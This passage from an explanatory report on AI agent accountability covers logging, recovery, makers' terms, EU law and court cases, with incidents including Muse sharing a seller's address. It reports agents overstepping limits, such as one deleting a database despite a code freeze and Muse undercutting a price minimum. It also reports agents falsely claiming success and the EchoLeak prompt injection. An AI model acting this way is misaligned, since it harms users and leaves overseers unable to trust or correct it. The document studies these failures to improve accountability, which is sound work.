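With staged changes, the agent works on a copy, and its changes reach the live system only when someone publishes them. Replit responded to the deletion by separating the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, later changes made in development do not directly modify live data. This separation would have protected Lemkin's records even though the agent ignored the freeze. The remaining risk is that someone publishes a harmful change without examining it.

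Recovery can also destroy evidence. The rollback that The Stack describes discards the conversation with the agent as well as changes to the app, so anyone who wants to investigate should save the records before rolling back. Logs and backups should also be kept where the agent's credentials cannot delete them, because otherwise the damage may be permanent. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

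People may disagree about what a good recovery is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare recovery plans for imaginary incidents. The researchers drew eight criteria from an initial group's explanations: how thorough, focused, fast and lasting a plan is, how likely it is to work, whether it avoids new harm, and how well it keeps people informed and respects the user's choices.

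In 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans, people tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. Their preferences also depended on context. For example, they gave more weight to communication and user choice in incidents involving mental health support. When two people judged the same pair of plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that picks a recovery plan by itself may therefore choose one its user would reject.

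Li and colleagues also created BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must repair harm on a real computer system. In one task, an agent has posted a link to confidential staff information in a public work channel. The agent then deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right place and tells the people concerned. The researchers trained a small model on the comparisons to choose among ten possible plans for each task. Evaluators preferred the agent's repairs with this model to its repairs without it an estimated 67% of the time.

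These results show what people find appealing, but not what works best in the long run. A quick repair could leave the cause in place or overwrite the evidence of it. BackBench also starts after someone has detected the harm, and the false claims of success suggest that detection is often the hard part. Repair can't undo a disclosure, such as when a colleague has already read someone's salary.

### Why a good record may not be enough

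In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that a detailed record can create a false sense of accountability. They examined 63 public documents about agents and checked which controls a reader could reconstruct from each. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described monitoring or traces. Only six made clear where someone could stop an action before it had consequences. Four described a check that was independent of the agent, two described a way to repair an action's effects, and one described how a person could challenge an action. Many others mentioned such controls without enough detail to show how they worked.

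These counts do not show how many products lack the controls. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and researchers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper. The pattern was similar, though, in the 17 documents that were not research papers, where nine clearly described traces and none clearly described recovery.

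One argument is that people use agents to avoid watching every step, but someone still has to check the work, so more depends on permissions, logs and points where the agent must stop. If a product offers mainly a log, users have to do the checking themselves, after the harm has happened. The people affected may not have access to the log.

Suppose a travel agent's AI system cancels the wrong passenger's ticket. The log might contain the exact request and the time, but the passenger doesn't know that an agent was involved, has no reference number for its action, and can't find anyone with the authority to restore the booking. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want to follow each consequential action through seven stages: permission, the action, its trace, a chance to stop it, an independent check, recovery, and a way to challenge it.

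This is a good reason not to treat logging as a complete answer. Accountability doesn't always require a detailed log, either. The owner of a small shop may keep poor records and still answer the phone, apologise and pay the refund. In a large company, though, the person who receives the complaint usually needs a record to find out which agent acted and who can correct it.

### What a log entry needs

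Two proposals list what investigators should have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on input from 23 experts and concentrates on attacks. The table combines their main requirements with Shi and DiFranzo's and applies them to the wrong refund.

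| What to record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the action, and who passed it on | Patel's email set off a trigger that the service manager had built | Who authorised the work |
| Whose identity and permissions the agent used | The agent's own account, limited to refunds | Whether it had more access than it should |
| The rule or approval that applied | Version 7 of the refund rule: up to £50 without approval | Whether the action was allowed, and whether a person decided |
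| The tool and the exact values sent to it | Refund £34, order 1128 | What the agent actually requested |
| What the agent had read | The complaint and a search result for order 1182 | Whether it made an error or followed a hidden instruction |
| The response, and the state before and after | Accepted at 03:12; payment failed the next day | What changed in the world |
| The model, instructions and tool versions | The versions running that night | Whether a recent update could be the cause |

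The version of the rule matters because the shop may since have lowered the limit to £20. The entry should also distinguish the autonomy the agent could have had from the autonomy it used in this case, as Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. For example, an agent that can ask for approval may not have asked this time.

One company's log may not contain everything in the table. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that the deployer's log may better show how a tool influenced the agent, while the tool provider's log may better show what the tool did. The shop would need both its own log and the payment service's, with a shared reference number to match the entries. A browser agent's log has to record what each click meant, such as pressing "Confirm refund", because a list of screen positions would be of little use.

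When records are missing, people may know what happened but not why. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential information by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The two failures may need different fixes. To investigate, they would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

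Such detailed records create risks because they may contain customers' messages, passwords or trade secrets, and an agent under an attacker's control might alter them. Pustozerova and colleagues want records that resist tampering, and they separate what a company stores from what it discloses in a report. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period by default, and for longer when an agent handles money or other high-risk work. The EU AI Act's logging rules set a minimum of six months, which may be too short to reveal an attack that builds up slowly, and they don't specify fields for tool calls or delegation.

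### How to test whether logs work

Both lists are reasoned proposals, and neither paper tests whether investigators with all this information reach the right conclusions. To test this directly, researchers could give people the records of agent runs they had not seen, some with a known fault and some without. They could then ask them to work out who authorised the action, which rule applied, what changed, what caused any problem and what still needed repair.

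Researchers could give some participants only the agent's summary, others the trace, and others the full log and records from outside services. The runs should include false claims of success, a trace that doesn't match the final state, and a log with an entry removed. Besides accuracy and time, researchers should measure how confident people are when they are wrong, because a clearer display could increase that confidence, as it did in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Runs without faults would show whether people were finding real problems or just suspecting everything.

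A company should test recovery separately. It can regularly restore a backup to another system, count the missing records and time the restore. Shi and DiFranzo also suggest studying whether affected people can get a correction, which tests more than the log. The shop could plant a wrong refund for a test customer, have that customer complain, and see whether an employee who had never used the agent could find and correct the error.

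## Who answers when an agent causes harm

Once an investigation has established what an agent did, someone still has to correct the harm or pay for it. If the refund agent pays the wrong J. Patel, the customer who was owed the refund will complain to the shop, and the shop can hardly excuse itself by blaming its software. It is less clear whether the shop can recover the money from the company that made the agent, because that depends largely on a contract the company wrote.

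### How Muse gave out a home address

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reports that within a day Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Robb was out and did not know anyone was coming, but Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

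Robb had permitted more than he realised. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, and this permission covered a reply template containing his address, which he had supplied as a pickup location. But he thought answering enquiries was separate from inviting a buyer to his building, and expected Muse to ask him before it invited anyone.

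Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gave him some reason to think so. It promises that Muse will ask the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Most people would probably consider a late-night visit from a stranger at least as sensitive as an email. However, Robb had chosen how much access each app got, and Meta tells users that this choice is theirs.

Muse has a separate program, the Sentinel, which must approve anything the agent does on the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, the user is notified about a proposed action only if no existing policy authorises it. Once Robb had selected "Allow Always", a policy covered Marketplace replies, so the control apparently worked as Meta designed it when it allowed this one without asking him.

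David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, gave the company's first public response. He promised to investigate but added that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had consistently followed instructions and asked for permission (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). After the review, he concluded that there had been "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

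Muse also suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake that no permission explains. Meta acknowledged this error when the Associated Press asked about it. The company therefore accepted fault when Muse disobeyed its user, but not when Muse acted within a setting the user had misunderstood.

Robb and Meta came to agree on which permission he had given, but in another case the user and Meta disagree. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, without permission. A Meta spokesman replied that this requires the user to turn on two settings, and Aten says he turned on neither. A dated record of every permission, with the exact wording the user saw, would help settle such disputes. Meta promises users a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do, but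 a list of actions is not enough to settle what a user agreed to.

### What the makers' terms assign

Agent makers' standard terms leave most of the responsibility for harm with the customer. The examples here are the US terms and policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Salesforce from 2025.

OpenAI's consumer terms, which cover ChatGPT, require users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. Its usage policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit and insurance. Under Anthropic's safety guidance for Claude in Chrome, users remain responsible for whatever Claude does on their behalf, including the messages it sends. Salesforce's policy on acceptable uses of AI applies to the organisation that deploys an agent, which must ensure that a person makes the final decision when an automated process makes decisions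 with legal or similarly significant effects.

| | ChatGPT (chat agent) | Claude in Chrome (browser agent) | Salesforce Agentforce (enterprise platform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person using the agent | Must check output and use it lawfully | Remains responsible for Claude's actions | Answers to the employer under workplace rules |
| The deployer | The user, on a personal account | The user, on a personal account | Must ensure its users comply, and keep a person in charge of significant decisions |
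| The most the maker owes under its standard limit | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater | Fees for the past 12 months, with some exceptions |

The limits on liability matter most when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Suppose a browser agent books a non-refundable $3,000 holiday for the wrong week, and its user has paid $20 a month for a year. OpenAI's limit would be $240 and Anthropic's $120. The user would lose at least $2,760, even if they proved that the agent had ignored the dates.

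Consumer law in many countries overrides some of these limits on liability, and OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in Europe. The limits also apply only between the parties to the contract. For example, the buyer who came to Robb's building had not agreed, as a buyer, to anything about Muse, and a shop's customer has not agreed to Salesforce's terms.

Companies whose services agents use are also assigning responsibility to account holders. The terms of Unity, which makes game development software, make a customer responsible for any AI agent that uses its account or credentials, and treat an agent's breach of the terms as the customer's own. Meta adopted a similar rule for Moltbook, the social network for agents that it acquired. According to AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*, users are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail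 to do there. Someone whose agent misbehaves on another company's service may therefore owe that company compensation but be able to recover very little from the agent's maker.

Makers can promise more to win customers' trust. Purchases that Muse makes through the payment service Link can qualify for free returns and for cover against loss or damage. If Muse orders the wrong kettle, a free return may be worth more to the buyer than any legal claim. There is no comparable remedy once an agent has revealed an address to a stranger.

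### What a system card can prove

A system card reports safety tests, and it can also serve as evidence of what the developer knew. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers how often the agent asked for confirmation, how often it refused prohibited tasks, how well it resisted prompt injection, and whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It also describes the safeguards OpenAI added in response.

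Either side in a dispute could use these figures. A user who lost data to a prompt injection could point to the agent's weaker results on attacks that required it to fetch sensitive information, and argue that OpenAI had foreseen the problem. OpenAI could answer that it had published the weakness and warned people to limit the agent's access. A court might reasonably ask whether an ordinary user would have seen those results, since few people read a technical report before using an agent.

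The card leaves out much of what a claimant would need. Its test results cover a pre-release version of the agent and can't show which settings a user had chosen months later. It contains no measure of whether people understood the confirmation prompts and no commitment about who pays when a prompt fails to appear. Most products in the AI Agent Index had no such document for the agent.

A similar card for Muse might not have helped Robb. In his case, Muse would have passed a test of whether an agent asks for permission when it should, because it already had permission. To predict the problem, Meta would have had to test what people think they are allowing when they choose "Allow Always".

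### What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act contains fairly detailed rules on human oversight, but most of them apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI used for hiring, credit scoring or school admissions. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for these uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

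| Provision | Main duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | Maker of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Maker, with some measures left to the deployer | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | Deployer of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
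| Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious; mark AI-generated content | Mainly the maker | August 2026; December 2026 for marking content from systems already on sale |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or interrupt it. Article 26 requires deployers to give these people the necessary training, authority and support. It also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

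An employee who has to approve 300 refunds a day without seeing the complaints could hardly meet the standard in Article 14. But a shop would not have to meet that standard, because its refund agent is not on the high-risk list.

Most general-purpose agents are also not high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. An agent is not high-risk just because someone could use it to reject job applicants. But if a company sets one up to do that, Article 25 can make the company the provider, the Act's term for the maker, with the maker's duties. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review, which helps it argue that unsupervised hiring was never an intended purpose. It is less clear how the Act treats an agent whose maker neither advertises nor excludes such uses.

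The deployer's duties also do not apply to private users, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone in Paris who uses an agent to sell an old keyboard would not have to keep logs or assign a trained person to supervise the agent.

Article 50 applies to more systems because it is not limited to the high-risk list. If a system interacts directly with people, its maker must design it so that they know it is an AI. If the keyboard sale had taken place in Paris, the buyer would arguably have had a right to know that a machine had written "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer might then have asked to hear from the seller before travelling, though disclosure would not have kept the address private.

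The Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not give an injured person a general right to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills that gap. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim without proving that the maker was careless, but only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A maker might therefore face a claim if its agent erased someone's family photos, but would not if the agent erased a shop's order list or issued a wrong refund.

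The directive also makes records more useful to claimants, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A maker that keeps poor logs of an agent's actions might then struggle to defend itself.

### What two court cases decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

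The tribunal described Air Canada as arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and found the airline negligent, because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether in a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy through the link, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded him C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

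The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the reasoning fits an agent that acts for a business. If a shop's agent promises a refund, the customer should not have to check whether the agent had authority to do so. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so he did not depend on the airline's records.

The case does not help much with the second half of the problem. Moffatt had no claim against the chatbot's developer, and the tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover its loss from anyone else.

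*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that acts for a shopper. Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet browser logging in to customers' accounts and shopping for them while appearing to be an ordinary Chrome browser. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping tools from Amazon (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026).

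The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports their reasoning that the user of an agent, rather than the company that made it, accesses the website. The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

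Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now, but the decision was about a temporary order and did not settle the lawsuit.

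The ruling is good for people who want to choose their own agent, but retailers might use the same reasoning against them. If the user is the one who visits the website, a retailer could argue that the user is also the one who placed a mistaken order. That doesn't automatically follow, because the court was interpreting laws against hacking. A person can count as the visitor to a website without having to pay for a fault in the software that took them there.

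### Signatures that record who authorised a purchase

Both kinds of dispute would be easier to resolve with reliable evidence of which agent was acting and what its user had approved. Engineers have developed one method for identifying the agent and another for showing what the user approved.

Signed web requests identify the agent. The company that operates the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers details such as the site's address and an expiry time. The site then fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. This method, called Web Bot Auth, builds on an existing internet standard, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests this way. Amazon could use such a signature to tell an agent from a person, but the signature contains nothing about what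 the agent's user wanted.

Purchase mandates record the approval. Google published a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its first version, a "cart mandate" covers a purchase that the buyer approves on the spot, and an "intent mandate" covers one that the agent may make later within stated limits. Suppose Dana asks an agent to buy a kettle for up to £40:

1. The agent visits a shop and signs its requests, so the shop knows which company operates it.
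2. The agent chooses a kettle. The shop prepares a cart containing that model at £36 plus £3 for delivery, and signs it to confirm that it will sell on those terms.
3. Dana's phone shows her the cart. She approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a key that the agent cannot use.
4. The payment company receives the signed approval, along with a notice that an AI agent took part, and the shop takes £39.

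The phone calculates the signature from the exact contents of the cart, so if anyone changes £39 to £93 afterwards, the signature no longer matches. If the shop sends a toaster, Dana can prove that she approved a kettle. But if the agent put a toaster in the cart and she approved it, the signature is evidence for the shop.

Suppose Dana wants the agent to wait for a sale. She signs an intent mandate for one kettle, up to £40, before Friday. If the agent buys a toaster overnight, the mandate is good evidence that it exceeded its authority. If it buys a flimsy kettle for £39.99, it has done what she signed, even though she would never have chosen that kettle. Her position would then resemble Robb's, although her instructions would be better documented.

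A mandate can't show that the buyer understood it, and it doesn't determine who pays. Similarly, under EU payment law, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. A signed cart approved by fingerprint is stronger evidence, but a court may still have to ask what the phone displayed.

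Mandates also cover only purchases. Muse moved no money when it gave out Robb's address, so a payment system would have recorded nothing. A similar signed approval could cover other serious actions. In Robb's case, it could name the buyer, the address and the time of the visit. This would amount to a well-designed confirmation prompt with a permanent copy, and would take Robb a few seconds per sale.

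### Whether approval transfers responsibility

The argument for holding users responsible is that only they can decide how much authority to give an agent. Robb wanted Muse to bargain for him and chose "Allow Always", and a buyer who agrees to collect a keyboard obviously needs to know where to go. If users could disown any result they hadn't foreseen, makers would probably have agents ask permission for everything, which would tire users.

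People who deal with an agent also need to be able to rely on its agreements. A seller's agent is useless for agreeing prices if the seller can withdraw whenever a price turns out to be too low. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, long predates current agents but already provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did.

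The comparison with a human assistant, often used to support this position, is weak because employers have protections that users of AI agents lack. An employer is generally bound by deals that an assistant makes with the employer's authority. But the assistant owes the employer loyalty and reasonable care, and most would know not to send a stranger to the house without mentioning it. If an assistant's carelessness harms the employer, the employer may have a claim against them. An AI agent cannot owe such duties or pay damages, so a user who is held responsible as an employer would be can claim only against the agent's maker, whose terms limit what the user can recover.

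The opposing argument is that people can accept responsibility only for what they understood they were approving. Canadian privacy law has a similar rule. Consent to the use or disclosure of personal information is valid only if it is reasonable to expect that the people concerned would understand the nature, purpose and consequences of that use or disclosure. The rule might not apply to Muse, since Meta could argue that Robb disclosed his own address using a tool. If it does apply, Robb's click would count as valid consent only if users in his position would have expected "Allow Always" to cover an invitation to their home.

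That standard also prevents people from escaping an unwelcome result just by claiming not to have understood, because it depends on what users could reasonably be expected to understand. Robb would have a weak case if the prompt had included, for example, "Muse may give buyers your address and arrange for them to visit".

The maker writes the permission prompt, and its wording can affect what users approve. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt explained the consequence. This is a strong reason to give the maker part of the responsibility for a bad approval. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone also applies, because a permission screen can leave users with the blame for actions they allowed without much understanding.

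The two arguments conflict less if they apply to different relationships. An approval should normally bind the user or deployer in dealings with outsiders, because they can't see the permission screen. Between the user and the maker, it should transfer responsibility to the user only for consequences that the prompt made reasonably clear. On this view, Robb would have to honour a sale that Muse agreed at a price within his limits, but Meta would be responsible for the offer $100 below his minimum and for much of what followed from sharing the address. Robb would keep some responsibility for choosing a permanent permission for an agent he was trying out.

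People who never approved anything need protection under either argument. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads what friends and family have written. Their messages may contain an address or a medical result, and it isn't clear that the user has the right to accept the privacy risk for them.

### What would settle it

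A court could settle the main question by ruling on a case where an agent stayed within a standing permission but did something most users would not have expected. The ruling would need to address the dispute between user and maker, which *Moffatt* did not decide, and whether a liability limit of $100 or a few months' fees still applies when the maker's prompt was unclear. Such a ruling may be slow to come, because most individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit and OpenAI's US consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration, which sets no precedent. Disputes between companies, like the one over Comet, are more likely to reach the higher courts, but they may never involve the question of what a user understood.

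Legislators could instead put the burden of proof on the maker. If a user disputes an action, the company would have to produce the permission, the wording on the screen and the log entry that connects them. This would place the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. Robb, for example, needed Meta's help to learn which permission Muse had used. EU regulators could also clarify when a general-purpose agent that a customer uses for hiring or lending becomes high-risk, and which company then has the maker's duties. They have until December 2027, when the postponed rules begin to apply.

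Companies could disclose more without waiting for either. Singleton's statement about earlier Muse complaints would be more informative if Meta published how many there were, how many involved a standing permission, and how many users said they had misread one. Meta could also publish both the prompt Robb saw and the new one, and test them. Researchers could show each version to several hundred people and ask whether a buyer might now receive their address without their being asked again. If most people who saw the old prompt answered no, Robb's mistake would look like a predictable result of the design. If most answered yes, Meta could argue much more convincingly that he had accepted the risk.
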